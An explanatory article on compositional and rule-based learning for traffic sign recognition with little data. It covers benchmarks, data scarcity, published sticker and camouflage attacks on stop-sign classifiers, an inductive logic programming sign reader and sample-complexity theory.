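# Compositional learning from shape and text for safety-critical perception with little data

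## What does it mean to recognise an object from its shape and text?

Compositional learning is an approach to machine perception in which a system first detects simple properties of an object, such as its outline or a word printed on it, and then combines them to decide what the object is. The more common approach today is to train one model that goes from pixels to an answer in a single pass. For example, software in a car can compute the label "stop sign" directly from the camera image, using a model trained on thousands of labelled pictures. A compositional system would instead use separate detectors for an eight-sided outline, the colour red and the word STOP, then combine their results to identify the sign.

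The direct approach is end-to-end learning, where a developer trains one model to map raw input to final output and prescribes no steps in between. Training fits a single function *f* so that *f(x)* is the right label for an image *x*. In compositional learning, the decision has the form *h(g₁(x), g₂(x), g₃(x))*. Each *g* is a component detector, a program or network that decides whether one component is present, and *h* is the rule that combines the detectors' outputs. A component is any simpler property or piece of the input that a person can name, like the octagon or the word. Both approaches can use neural networks, since the detector that reads the word is often one. But in compositional learning, a person chooses which components to detect and can inspect each detector's output.

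Generalisation means correct recognition of inputs that did not occur in training, for example a stop sign on an unfamiliar street in the rain. Compositional generalisation is the more demanding case in which the components are familiar but never occurred together in training. AARoads Wiki's *Stop sign* mentions blue and green stop signs on private property in Hawaii. A system trained on red stop signs and blue parking signs has had examples of each component of a blue stop sign, but not of the combination. It will recognise the blue stop sign if *h* requires only the word, but not if *h* requires the colour red. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when the input is dirty, covered, deliberately altered or drawn from new conditions.

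### The same message several times over

Road authorities design signs that suit detection by components. The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the manual that governs signs on United States roads, standardises colours and shapes so that road users can promptly recognise each class of sign. It reserves the octagon for STOP, the downward-pointing triangle for YIELD and a sideways pennant for no-passing zones. It also advises against mounting another sign on the back of a stop sign if the edges would stick out and hide the octagon. Because a stop sign conveys its message through shape, colour and text, a driver who cannot read the word under snow can still use the outline to identify the sign.

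Other countries follow similar conventions with local differences. The 1968 treaty on road signs has 75 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*. It allows the word on a stop sign to be in English or the national language, and the sign to be circular, as AARoads Wiki notes. A complete list of components for Michigan therefore misses some that are used elsewhere.

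The redundancy between shape and text also varies across signs. In the American manual, a diamond is used for the whole warning series, and a rectangle may give a regulation, a warning or directions to the next town. For these signs, the shape only narrows the choice, and the symbol or words are needed to identify the sign. Speed limits are the hardest case because only the digits distinguish a 30 from an 80, so a detector can't use the outline to correct a misread digit.

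Partial redundancy still has some value when a sign is new. The Federal Highway Administration lets state and local agencies introduce new worded signs without prior experiments if the signs have the same shape and colour as standard signs with the same function. A driver who has never seen the wording can tell from the yellow diamond that the sign is a warning. A component-based system could in principle do the same, whereas a classifier with a fixed list of labels has no label for the new sign.

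If a sign's shape, colour and text are fully redundant, and the detectors for them each err on 5% of images with independent errors, a majority vote among the three errs on about 0.7%. This low rate depends on the errors being independent, which real roads do not guarantee, because glare, darkness and distance can obscure the outline, colour and lettering together. A few stickers in the middle of the sign are a more favourable case because they leave the outline intact.

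### From colour filters to convolutional networks

Reading signs by their components is the older idea. Early systems ran hand-written filters for colour, shape and edges and passed the results to a simple classifier. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, describe such systems as effective in controlled settings but fragile when light or viewpoint changed, and say they took a lot of manual engineering. Some were recognisably compositional. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, in *Man vs. Computer*, mention a 2007 system that used the shape and colour of a detected sign to choose which of several neural networks should read it. Another system from that year read speed limits digit by digit, and got 89% of American and 90% of European limits right on a test of 281 signs. Each group tested on its own, mostly private images, so nobody could tell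 which method was best.

Stallkamp's group built the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in 2010. It contains 51,840 cropped images in 43 classes, with exactly 30 images of each of 1,728 physical signs. The classes vary widely in size, and speed-limit signs account for a third of the images.

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues report in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* that more than 20 teams entered the first, online stage of a 2011 competition using the benchmark. The two best teams used convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image and combine the responses into larger patterns. They scored 98.98% and 98.97%, below the human test subjects' 99.81%. In the final, which used new images, a committee of convolutional networks scored higher than the best person. The columns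 on the right show the results by type of sign.

| Method | All signs (%) | Speed limits (%) | Danger signs (%) | Signs with a unique look (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of convolutional networks | 99.46 | 99.47 | 99.07 | 99.22 |
| Best human | 99.22 | 98.32 | 99.21 | 100.00 |
| Average human | 98.84 | 97.63 | 98.67 | 100.00 |
| Single multi-scale convolutional network | 98.31 | 98.61 | 98.03 | 98.63 |
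| Random forest on hand-designed edge features | 96.14 | 95.95 | 92.08 | 98.73 |
| Linear classifier on hand-designed edge features | 95.68 | 95.37 | 93.73 | 98.63 |

The lead over humans should not carry much weight, because it is only 0.24 points over one person, and the average human score dropped by almost a percentage point between the two stages, which used different images and different people. The differences between types of sign are more interesting. On signs with a distinctive look, such as the stop sign, the old hand-designed features did as well as the single convolutional network. The learned features did better on the digits of speed limits and the small icons inside warning triangles. When they made mistakes, most methods confused signs of the same general shape.

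The winning committee made about 68 mistakes on the 12,630 test images, and Stallkamp and colleagues traced more than 15% of them to images of a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign. The committee failed when over-exposure had mostly erased the sign's yellow centre. People rarely have trouble with this class because its shape is unique. One sign is weak evidence, but a separate shape detector ought to catch this kind of failure.

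End-to-end learning nevertheless became the norm. All 19 models that Zhao and colleagues compared in 2026 are trained neural networks, and none uses hand-written colour or shape filters.

### Why examples run short

High benchmark scores mostly reflect performance on common signs. GTSRB covers only 43 of the 70 classes labelled for it, because classes with fewer than nine usable physical signs were dropped. That was sensible for a competition, but a car also has to recognise signs from the other 27 classes.

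Even the largest current collection of signs has classes with few images. Zhao and colleagues merged sign datasets from around the world into TS-1M, which has 454 classes and roughly 975,000 images before the addition of artificially altered copies, an average of more than 2,100 per class. They then tested models separately on the classes with fewer than 40 test images. Every class is split between training and test images in the same proportion, so these rare classes have fewer than about 180 training images each, including altered copies. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, fell from 92.6% on the full test set to 83.8% on the rare classes. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, fell from 94.3% to 87.8%. CLIP, a vision-language model (one pretrained on images together with text), fell only from 95.3% to 92.9%. Text may not be the only reason for CLIP's smaller drop, since CLIP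 also differs from the other two models in architecture and pretraining data, and Zhao and colleagues decline to name language as the sole cause.

The numbers are even smaller for a single country. A Canadian collection in their survey has 204 images for 39 classes, about five per class. TT100K, a Chinese dataset, includes categories with fewer than ten instances, and *Contrastive Learning-Driven Traffic Sign Perception* (2025) found that two standard detection networks did badly on several of them. Pooling data from several countries only partly helps, because signs with the same meaning look different from country to country and each dataset defines its classes differently. Zhao's team had to review all 454 categories by hand to reconcile the definitions.

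Unusual conditions thin the data further:

- **Night.** *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) introduced 6,004 images of Indian roads, in which a few classes again supply a large share of the signs.
- **Rare objects.** *SearchAD* (2026) drew on eleven driving datasets for 90 rare classes, among them signs that someone has temporarily invalidated. Each of the 30 rarest classes has fewer than 250 images for training and validation, and some have fewer than 50.
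- **Damage.** *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) used inspection records from National Highways, the English road operator. Its 970 pairs of photographs include 184 cases of a detached or insecure sign face and only 20 of vandalism.

Labelling also takes work. Stallkamp and colleagues wanted a human score on the complete GTSRB test set, but found the job so tedious and tiring that they gave it to one carefully chosen person, who did it over several sessions.

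Examples of failure are also scarce, because as a system improves, its errors become so rare that ordinary testing hardly ever finds one. If a system has a true error rate *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error is *(1 − p)ⁿ*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about *3/p*. To show with 95% confidence that a system misreads fewer than one sign in a million, a tester needs it to read about three million signs in a row without a mistake. The 12,630 images in the GTSRB test set come from only 421 physical signs, and 30 pictures of the same sign are not 30 independent trials. Even a perfect score would only show, with the same confidence, that the error rate per sign is below about 0.7%. More data of the same kind lowers this bound very slowly, which is one reason to look for methods that build in some knowledge of what a sign is.

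### Stickers on a stop sign

Random sampling is even less informative when somebody wants the system to fail. An adversarial attack deliberately changes an input to cause a wrong prediction. Some attacks alter the image file. A physical attack alters the real object, so it has to work when a camera captures that object from different distances and angles.

In the best-known case with road signs, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, up to 40 feet away. A convolutional network trained on American signs labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, the network gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It recognised the sign without stickers every time. A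 second network, trained on GTSRB with its stop signs replaced by American ones, labelled a stop sign with stickers as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

These attack success rates count only signs that the network labels correctly when unaltered, and here an attack succeeds only if it produces the particular wrong label the attacker wanted. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the inside of the model (a white-box setting) and cropped each image by hand before classification. The American network was also modest, with 91% accuracy on unaltered images (its clean accuracy). It knew only the 17 most common of the 47 signs in its dataset, again because the rest had too few examples. With looser, partly random crops, the attacker's chosen label came up less often, in 70% of cases for the American network and 60% for the German one. But any wrong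 label matters to a car at a junction, and the networks still gave one in 90% and 100% of cases respectively.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised a sharper objection by showing that the stickers did not fool the standard detectors of the time. A classifier receives an already cropped picture of a sign, while a detector must find the sign in a whole street scene and label it, as a car has to. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) also records this result in its history of physical attacks. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their attack worked on detectors too.

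Later attacks were harder to notice. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) presented AdvCam, a method that disguises adversarial changes to an object as ordinary wear. Stain-like patterns on a stop sign led a general-purpose image classifier to label it "barbershop" with high confidence. The paper gives no success rate for the sign, so this result only demonstrates that such an attack can work. For other objects, such as mailboxes and backpacks, people judged the camouflaged images natural 80.7% of the time, against 19.0% for images with a conspicuous adversarial patch.

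A person can still see that the stickered sign and the stained one are red octagons with the word STOP on them. End-to-end classifiers failed even though these components were still recognisable, which gave researchers a reason to return to components. *A Logic-based Compositional Generalisation Approach for Robust Traffic Sign Detection* (Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2023) cites both attacks and proposes a sign reader that works from shape, colour and text.

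## Can a stop sign be learned from two pictures?

The University of Surrey team described its sign reader in two 2023 papers. Chaghazardi and colleagues presented one, which covers stop signs and 45 speed limits, at a workshop on compositional generalisation. *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2023), presented at the International Conference on Logic Programming (ICLP), covers only stop signs. In both, a learning program received one picture of a stop sign and one of a different sign, and found a rule that classified every test image correctly. But the system already had most of its ability to read a sign before it received the two pictures.

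### From a photograph to a list of facts

The learning program never receives pixels. Other software first turns each photograph into a short list of statements about the sign, and the program learns from these lists. A photograph of a stop sign goes through five steps:

1. Rembg, a Python tool based on a deep network, cuts the sign out of its background.
2. A bilateral filter smooths away noise but keeps edges sharp.
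3. Colour masks pick out the pixels whose values fall in a preset range, such as the reds. The software drops small patches and tidies up the masks.
4. One routine traces the outline of each coloured region, and another approximates the outline with a polygon.
5. EasyOCR, an optical character recognition (OCR) package that uses deep networks, reads words and digits. A word counts as STOP if the two have at least three letters in common, so "stp" and "top" also pass.

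Steps 2 to 4 use hand-written routines from OpenCV, a standard image-processing library, and need no training images. For a stop sign named `p1` and a 30 speed limit named `n1`, the output is:

| Component | Stop sign | 30 speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | `has_colour(p1, red)`, `has_colour(p1, white)` | `has_colour(n1, red)`, `has_colour(n1, white)` |
| Shape | `has_shape(p1, octagon)` | `has_shape(n1, circle)` |
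| Text | `has_word(p1, p1_w1)`, `closely_match(p1_w1, stop)` | `has_number(n1, n1_d1)`, `has_digits(n1_d1, 30)` |

Here `p1_w1` names the word that EasyOCR found on `p1`. One fact records that the sign has this word, and another records that the word resembles STOP. These steps are the component detectors *g*, and the learning program has to find the rule *h* that combines their outputs.

### How a program searches for a rule

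The rule comes from inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that works on logical statements. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, define the task by three sets. *B* is the background knowledge, here the facts about colour, shape and text. *E⁺* holds the positive examples, such as the statement that `p1` is a stop sign. *E⁻* holds the negative examples, such as the false statement that `n1` is a stop sign. The program searches for a hypothesis *H*, a set of rules, such that

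*B ∪ H ⊨ e* for every *e* in *E⁺*, and *B ∪ H ⊭ e* for every *e* in *E⁻*.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so if everything on the left is true, *e* must be true too. ILP systems usually treat anything missing from *B* as false, so a sign without a `has_word` fact has no word. Many systems relax the definition to allow for mistakes in the examples, and the Surrey team asks only for a rule that covers as many positives and as few negatives as possible.

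Without restrictions, infinitely many rules are possible, so a person has to limit their form. The Surrey team tried two ILP systems, Aleph and Metagol, which set these limits differently.

Aleph uses mode declarations, a list of the predicates (such as `has_shape`) that may appear in a rule and the kinds of argument they take. It picks a positive example and builds the bottom clause, the most specific rule that covers the example and obeys the declarations. For `p1` this would be:

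```
traffic_sign(A, stop_sign) :-
    has_colour(A, red), has_colour(A, white),
    has_shape(A, octagon),
    has_word(A, W), closely_match(W, stop).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Aleph then looks for a more general rule by keeping only some of the five conditions. By default it tries short rules first and scores each one by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negatives.

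With very few examples, many rules fit equally well. The condition `closely_match` only works if `has_word` has already supplied the word *W*, which leaves 24 possible combinations of conditions. All 24 cover `p1`. The speed limit sign `n1` is also red and white but has no octagon and no word, so 20 of the 24 exclude it. Aleph can't determine from one pair of pictures which of these 20 will work on new signs.

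Metagol uses metarules, which are templates for whole rules with blanks in place of the predicates. The Surrey team supplied six, including Identify, *P(x, y) ← Q(x, y)*, and Chain, *P(x, y) ← Q(x, z), R(z, y)*. Metagol fills in the blanks by trying to prove a positive example. Suppose the example is `traffic_sign(p1, stop)`. Identify fails because no fact links `p1` directly to `stop`. Chain needs something in between. The colour facts lead from `p1` to `red`, but nothing leads from `red` to `stop`, and the shape fact gets stuck at `octagon` in the same way. The word fact leads to `p1_w1`, and `closely_match` leads from there to `stop`. The proof succeeds with *P* = `traffic_sign`, *Q* = `has_word` and *R* = `closely_match`:

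```
traffic_sign(A, stop_sign) :-
    has_word(A, W),
    closely_match(W, stop).
```

Metagol then checks the negative example. The speed limit has no word, so the rule doesn't cover it and the search ends.

The published rule, printed here, has `stop_sign` in its conclusion and `stop` in its last condition. It fits Chain exactly only if both names refer to the same thing, as in the proof above. If they do, the published facts and metarules allow only one route from a sign to its class, through the word. This explains why a single pair was enough for Metagol, but it also means that the pictures did very little to determine the rule. Cropper and Dumančić attribute Metagol's strong bias to its metarules and call choosing suitable metarules for a new task a major unsolved problem.

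### The experiment

The base dataset has ten stop signs, ten speed limit signs reading 45, and ten other signs that serve as negatives, all from Wikimedia Commons. For each of the two target signs, the team randomly drew equal numbers of positives and negatives for training and tested on the rest. Guessing would therefore score 50%. They repeated the draw ten times for the workshop paper and a hundred times for the ICLP paper.

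Metagol reached 100% from one pair of images for both stop signs and speed limits. Aleph scored about 65% on stop signs with two pairs and reached 100% with eight, by which point it had found the same rule as Metagol. The speed-limit rule has the same form: a sign is a 45 limit if it has a number and the number's digits are 45.

The workshop paper includes a Siamese network, which is designed to learn from few examples. It passes two images through identical copies of one network and learns a distance that should be near 0 for two signs of the same kind and near 1 otherwise. Both papers also include a public convolutional network (CNN) trained on GTSRB, the German benchmark. The team tested all the systems on stop signs altered by two attacks, RP2 and AdvCam. RP2 adds black and white stickers and was used in three styles, while AdvCam disguises its changes as stains. The table shows accuracy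 in per cent.

| | CNN, workshop paper | CNN, ICLP paper | Siamese network | Aleph | Metagol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 35,000 | GTSRB | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| Unaltered signs | 97.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RP2, subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| RP2, graffiti | 0 | 0 | 35.9 | 100 | 100 |
| RP2, abstract art | 0 | 6.6 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| AdvCam | 83.3 | 66.6 | 47.5 | 100 | 100 |

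The accuracies in the top line come from different tests. The CNN scored 97.6% on the GTSRB test set, while the other systems' scores come from the Wikimedia pictures. This barely weakens the team's conclusion, because a network with that score plainly recognises ordinary signs. The team doesn't explain why the same public CNN did better on one attack and worse on another in the ICLP paper.

### What was left to learn

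The rule Metagol learned combines two conditions, both about the text, and ignores shape and colour. Chaghazardi and colleagues attribute the method's robustness to its use of high-level features such as colour, shape and text, but the octagon detector could be wrong on every image without changing any decision. The experiment is therefore evidence that OCR can still read a sign with these stickers and stains on it, but it provides no evidence that shape and text back each other up.

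Aleph, unlike Metagol, could use the octagon. The rule "a stop sign is an octagon" has one condition fewer than the rule Aleph chose, and Aleph normally tries shorter rules first. It probably rejected this one because the polygon routine failed to find eight sides in some of the photographs, although the team gives no accuracy figures for the individual detectors. In the ICLP paper, the team suggests using deep networks to extract shapes and symbols in future, and in 2024 the group used logical rules to help train a neural network.

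Relying on the word alone can fail in simple ways. Chaghazardi and colleagues motivate compositional generalisation with stop signs in other languages, but this rule misses a Mexican stop sign, even though it is a red octagon, because its word, ALTO, shares only two letters with STOP. The rule would also miss an English sign with stickers over any two letters. It also accepts the word STOP where there is no stop sign and, on a literal reading of the three-letter test, the words SHOP and POST.

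Before the system learned from the two pictures, a person had already chosen `closely_match` as a predicate and `stop` as a word worth matching. The same person could have written "if the word looks like STOP, it is a stop sign" without any pictures, and that rule would have scored the same 100%. The experiment shows that an ILP system can recover an obvious rule from very little data once somebody has supplied the right vocabulary. A harder test would use a rule that the designers could not guess in advance.

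The method is still explainable. If the system misses a stop sign, an engineer can check the list of facts to see whether EasyOCR failed to read the word. The rules are also easy to extend. Chaghazardi and colleagues describe a rule for warning signs that requires a picture of an animal. To cover a new species, a developer adds one fact, that the new symbol is an animal, and nothing needs retraining.

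### Counting the data behind the detectors

Two pictures were enough to learn the rule, but the system as a whole learned from many more. EasyOCR and the background remover are both deep networks trained on other images, which the Surrey team doesn't count. The comparison of 2 with 35,000 therefore includes the training images for only the last step of one system, but for every step of the other.

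The tasks also differ. The CNN learned to tell 43 classes apart from an average of about 800 images per class, while Metagol learned to answer one yes-or-no question.

None of this makes the saving unreal. A developer who wants to add another worded sign can use the same OCR package and may need only a picture or two. Whether the total is smaller depends on how often the detectors get reused. Suppose that training the detectors takes *D* images, after which each new class needs *m* more, and that an end-to-end model needs *n* images per class. For *K* classes the compositional system uses less data in total if

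*D + Km < Kn*, or equivalently *K > D / (n − m)*.

If *D* were a million, with *n* = 814 and *m* = 2, the detectors would reduce the total number of images needed only after about 1,230 kinds of sign. That is more than any single country is likely to have, but a text reader is also useful for invoices and shop fronts, and a developer who downloads one doesn't have to train it. There are therefore two numbers to report, the number of new sign images a developer needs and the number of images the whole system has learned from. The Surrey result concerns the first. An end-to-end model can also start from a pretrained network, but the Siamese network in this experiment apparently did not.

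Human effort should be counted too, though it is harder to measure. The team chose the predicates, the colour ranges and the three-letter threshold by hand. Cropper and Dumančić say that expert-designed background knowledge is often difficult and expensive to obtain, and that heavy reliance on it is a common criticism of ILP.

### Small tests and borrowed attacks

The test sets are tiny. Aleph reached 100% with eight pairs, which left only four images for testing in each draw. The Siamese network reached 100% with nine pairs, which left only two. The hundred random draws all reuse the same 20 pictures. Even if all ten stop signs are independent samples, recognizing all ten only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rule misses fewer than about 26% of such signs. The pictures were also clear views of a single sign. In a street scene, a tool that keeps the most prominent object might keep a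 bus instead of the sign.

Neither paper gives the number of attacked photographs. The CNN's scores of 6.6% and 66.6% would fit one correct answer in fifteen and two in three. Even with fifteen images, a difference between 0% and 100% is too large to put down to chance, so the small sample does not undermine the finding that OCR worked despite the RP2 stickers and the networks did not. But it is too small to estimate how reliable the system would be on a road. Every attacked image shows a stop sign, so a program that always answered "stop" would have scored 100% on all four attacks, and only the ten unaltered negatives test for this error.

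A more serious problem is that nobody designed an attack against the Surrey system itself. The designers of RP2 tuned their stickers to two convolutional networks, one of them built from the same public code as the CNN in the table. Duan and colleagues made AdvCam's stains to fool a network even less like the Surrey system: VGG-19, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. Even the CNN classified most of the AdvCam images correctly, which suggests that an attack on one system may do limited harm to another, so the ILP rules' perfect score on those images is weaker evidence of robustness.

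The Siamese network's results partly address this objection, since the RP2 stickers were not made for that network either and it still scored between 0% and 36%. But a network trained on 18 clean pictures from Wikimedia might fail on any photographs from a different camera, with or without stickers. The team would have needed photographs of the same signs from the same positions without stickers to separate the two explanations. They report none, so the table can only give accuracy on attacked images, not an attack success rate.

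A fair comparison would give every system the same images and the same question. The neural networks would start from pretrained weights, since the ILP system starts from pretrained OCR, and the comparison would report the data behind both. It would also include a hand-written rule as a baseline, to show what the learning adds. Some signs would have no words and some would be in other languages, with photographs taken from a distance and at night. If a system recognized about 300 independent stop signs without a miss, that would put its miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The attack tests would need stickers designed against EasyOCR and the background remover in a white-box setting. The ILP rules might still perform best, particularly if they used the octagon when the word was unreadable.

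### Rule learners that find their own components

An earlier ILP system, Logical Vision, depended much less on pretrained networks and used hand-written geometry in place of many training images. In *Meta-Interpretive Learning from Noisy Images*, Muggleton, Dai and colleagues (2018) combined Metagol with a search for shapes in the image. The software draws random lines across a picture and marks points of high contrast as possible edges. It fits an ellipse to a few of these points, looks for more edge points halfway between them, and revises the ellipse until it matches the new points.

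With 40 artificial drawings as training images, Logical Vision distinguished regular polygons from irregular ones with 100% accuracy, while a standard classifier using features from a convolutional network reached 59%. For triangles, the scores were 100% and 91%. Each drawing contains one clean polygon, which suits a program with a built-in concept of an edge.

Muggleton and colleagues also tested whether Logical Vision could tell if the light in real photographs came from the north, east, south or west. The photographs showed the moon and protists, which are microscopic organisms. Rotating the originals produced 360 images of each subject, of which 232 were kept for testing. From one labelled image, Logical Vision learned a rule about where a rounded object is brightest. On the moon images, the statistical classifiers outperformed it only after about 100 training images. On the protist images,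 only one classifier outperformed it, after more than 30 training images. The researchers had marked the organism's position for the classifiers but not for Logical Vision.

The phrase "one image" again omits some of the data used. The component that separates object from background had learned from five images in which a person had marked the object. The researchers also chose one setting of the system by checking rules learned from one image against the rest of the 128 training images. Most of those images only helped to set that one number, so Logical Vision still seems to learn from less data. It was also slow, taking six to ten seconds per photograph on a laptop.

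A third experiment used camera frames from robot football, and the learned rule combined different components. It classifies a small region of the image as part of the ball if the region is partly white and lies next to one that is mostly green. The rule learner was more accurate than a decision tree at every training size, and the gap was largest when there were few examples. However, part of this advantage came from a better description of the image, because the tree had only the colours of each region to work with, while the rule could also use the region's neighbours.

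Real photographs also required a change to Metagol. The ordinary version searches for rules that prove every positive example, so one wrong label or misread component can leave it without a rule. The noise-tolerant version learns from many small random samples, scores each rule on the remaining examples and keeps the best. The Surrey team used ordinary Metagol, and its perfect scores imply that OCR read every training image well enough, which would be much less likely with dirty signs at night.

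Other systems handle doubtful facts by not treating them as strictly true or false. In ∂ILP, a 2018 system that Cropper and Dumančić describe, every fact has a value between 0 and 1, so a blurred word could count as probably STOP. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) also discusses αILP, a 2023 system in which object recognition models turn an image into facts and a neural network learns how much weight to give each candidate rule. Both systems get their components from separate recognition models, so, as with the Surrey system, the number of examples they learn from leaves out the data used to train those models.

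Recent work tries to remove this dependence. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* introduces NeurRL, a neural network that learns rules directly from raw numerical data. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) explains how to extract the rules from such a network after training. The weights leading into each node must add up to 1. Multiplying all the layers' weight matrices then gives a table with one row per rule, and the facts whose weights exceed a threshold become the rule's conditions. *ANDRE* (2026) likewise treats the search for rules as minimising error over labelled examples. It notes that neural networks normally expect fixed-size inputs, which makes it hard for them to search over rules with varying combinations of conditions.

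Dai and Muggleton (2021) had already trained the component detector and the rules together in *Abductive Knowledge Induction from Raw Data*. Their system, MetaAbd, starts with an untrained neural network and a Metagol-style rule learner. It was more accurate and needed less data than the systems they compared it with, and its reported number of training examples includes those used to train the detector.

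## Why might learning the components take less data?

Learning components can save data because different signs share them. Suppose a country's signs use 5 shapes, 5 colours and 40 symbols, where a word or number counts as one symbol. These can form 5 × 5 × 40 = 1,000 combinations, but there are only 5 + 5 + 40 = 50 component values to learn. A classifier that treats every combination as a separate class needs 30,000 images at 30 per class. In a compositional system, each image is an example of a shape, a colour and a symbol at once, so 1,200 images can include each symbol 30 times and each shape and each colour 240 times. In general, *K* kinds of component with *V* values each can form *Vᴷ* combinations from only *KV* values.

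The saving is smaller on real roads because authorities use few of the possible combinations. If a country has 43 signs and 40 symbols, almost every symbol is on only one sign, and a developer needs nearly as many images as before. Signs have more of their smaller parts in common, since ten digits make up every speed limit and 26 letters make up every English word. The figure of 30,000 is also too high for a real end-to-end network, which uses the same early layers for every class and so learns something about one sign from pictures of another.

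### What the training images have to cover

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) sets out conditions that guarantee correct results on new combinations. It studies the reverse of recognition, in which a model draws an image from a description. If *z₁*, ..., *z_K* describe the components, the image is

*f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), ..., φ_K(z_K))*.

Each *φ* draws one component, and the composition function *C* puts the drawings together, for example by placing one object in front of another. A model that matches *f* perfectly on the training images will also match it on new combinations under three main conditions:

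- **Compositional support.** Every value that a component takes in the test also occurs somewhere in training.
- **Sufficient support.** Each value occurs in enough different contexts to reveal everything it contributes to the image. If one object always hides the same part of another, no training image shows that part.
- **A shared composition function.** The model combines its components in the same way as the process that produced the images.

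The experiments used small images of two simple figures, one of which could cover the other. The main training set included every setting of each figure, but only with the other figure at one of a few base settings. A compositional model and a single network of the same size both did well on new images of this kind. Across all combinations, the compositional model reached an R² of 0.951, where 1 is a perfect match, while the single network got −0.500, which is worse than drawing the average image every time.

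Breaking the conditions hurt the compositional model too. When some positions never occurred in training, its R² fell to 0.895, with the errors concentrated at exactly those positions. When the two figures were always close enough that one partly hid the other, R² fell to 0.589. One variant violated sufficient support by design and still reached 0.979, so the conditions are enough for success but not always necessary.

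For traffic signs, compositional support is easy to check because it only requires that every shape, colour and symbol appear in the training set. Sufficient support is harder to get. Standard American octagons are all red and carry the word STOP, so a network trained on them with the label "octagon" might learn to detect the word instead of the shape. It would also need to see other octagons, such as the bare backs of stop signs. A hand-written polygon routine like the Surrey team's avoids this problem because its author defines what an octagon is. The composition function is the easiest part because road authorities publish it in their manuals. But the theorem assumes exact descriptions of every training image and a perfect fit, and it is about drawing images rather than recognising them, so recognition networks need separate tests on unfamiliar combinations.

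### Dividing a network into modules

A related result concerns modular networks, which consist of several smaller networks that each process part of the input. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, calculated how many examples such a network needs as *m* grows, where *m* is the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. For a single network the number grows exponentially with *m*. For a modular network it does not depend on *m* at all, provided that the task is a sum of the form

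*y(x) = (1/√k) Σⱼ yⱼ(Uⱼᵀx)*.

Here each *Uⱼ* extracts a few numbers from the input, and *yⱼ* uses only those. Each module therefore has a small problem to learn, however large the input is. The exponential growth for the single network comes partly from an assumption. Boopathy's team assumed, following earlier work, that the number of ways the target function can vary grows exponentially with *m*. Signs also fit the formula only roughly, because a vote among detectors is a sum followed by a threshold.

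A modular network has to learn which part of the input each module should use. On a task built from sine waves, an ordinary modular network did worse than a single network. Boopathy and colleagues then added a procedure that looks for a good division of the input before the main training. With it, the modular network needed fewer examples than either the ordinary modular network or the single network. It was also the most accurate on Compositional CIFAR-10, where the network has to name the subject of each of several small photographs joined into one input. It recognised combinations of subjects that were absent from training. The number of examples it needed still grew with the size of the input, which the team attributes to the difficulty of training modular networks. The developer of a compositional sign reader avoids this search by choosing the components and labelling them.

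### Labels for the steps in between

Recent theory about language models can help estimate how useful such labels are. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) consider an unknown function *f* that takes a string of symbols and outputs the next one. A program adds each new symbol to the string and applies *f* again, and the symbol from step *T* is the final answer. An end-to-end learner trains only on inputs and final answers, while a learner with supervised steps also gets all the symbols in between. Both must then predict the final answer for new inputs.

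The number of examples needed depends on how varied the candidate functions are. The standard measure is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that the functions in a class can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern. Joshi and colleagues proved that, ignoring logarithms of the error, end-to-end learning to an error rate *e* takes at most on the order of *Td/e* examples, and that for some classes the growth with *T* is unavoidable. With supervised steps, about *d* log *T*/*e* examples are enough. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran removed the remaining dependence on *T* in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (April 2026). The constant in their bound can be much larger than *d* for some classes, but for linear rules they get the best possible dependence on *d*.

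In one of their examples, *f* contains a secret string that begins with *T* zeros and continues with unpredictable zeros and ones. Given the beginning of the string, *f* outputs the next digit, and given anything else it outputs 0. A learner can start *f* from one zero, two zeros, and so on up to *T* zeros. After *T* steps, each start reaches a different one of the unpredictable digits, so a learner who sees only final answers needs about *T* examples to find them all, while a learner who sees every step can read all *T* digits from the single example that starts with *T* zeros.

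This is an extreme case. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that almost any rate of growth between constant and linear occurs for some class of functions, so end-to-end learning sometimes needs little or no more data than learning the components.

Supervising the intermediate steps can also make learning faster to compute. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) studied a task where a network must determine whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the input is odd or even. A guess that has all but one of the hidden positions right still matches the true answer only half the time, so a learner can't tell from final answers that it is getting closer. If the training data also say whether the count is odd or even for pairs of hidden positions, then for groups of four and so on, a simple recurrent network provably learns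 the task in a reasonable number of training steps. As a visual example, Wies and colleagues cite SATNet, a network that could not solve Sudoku puzzles presented as images without labels for the individual digits.

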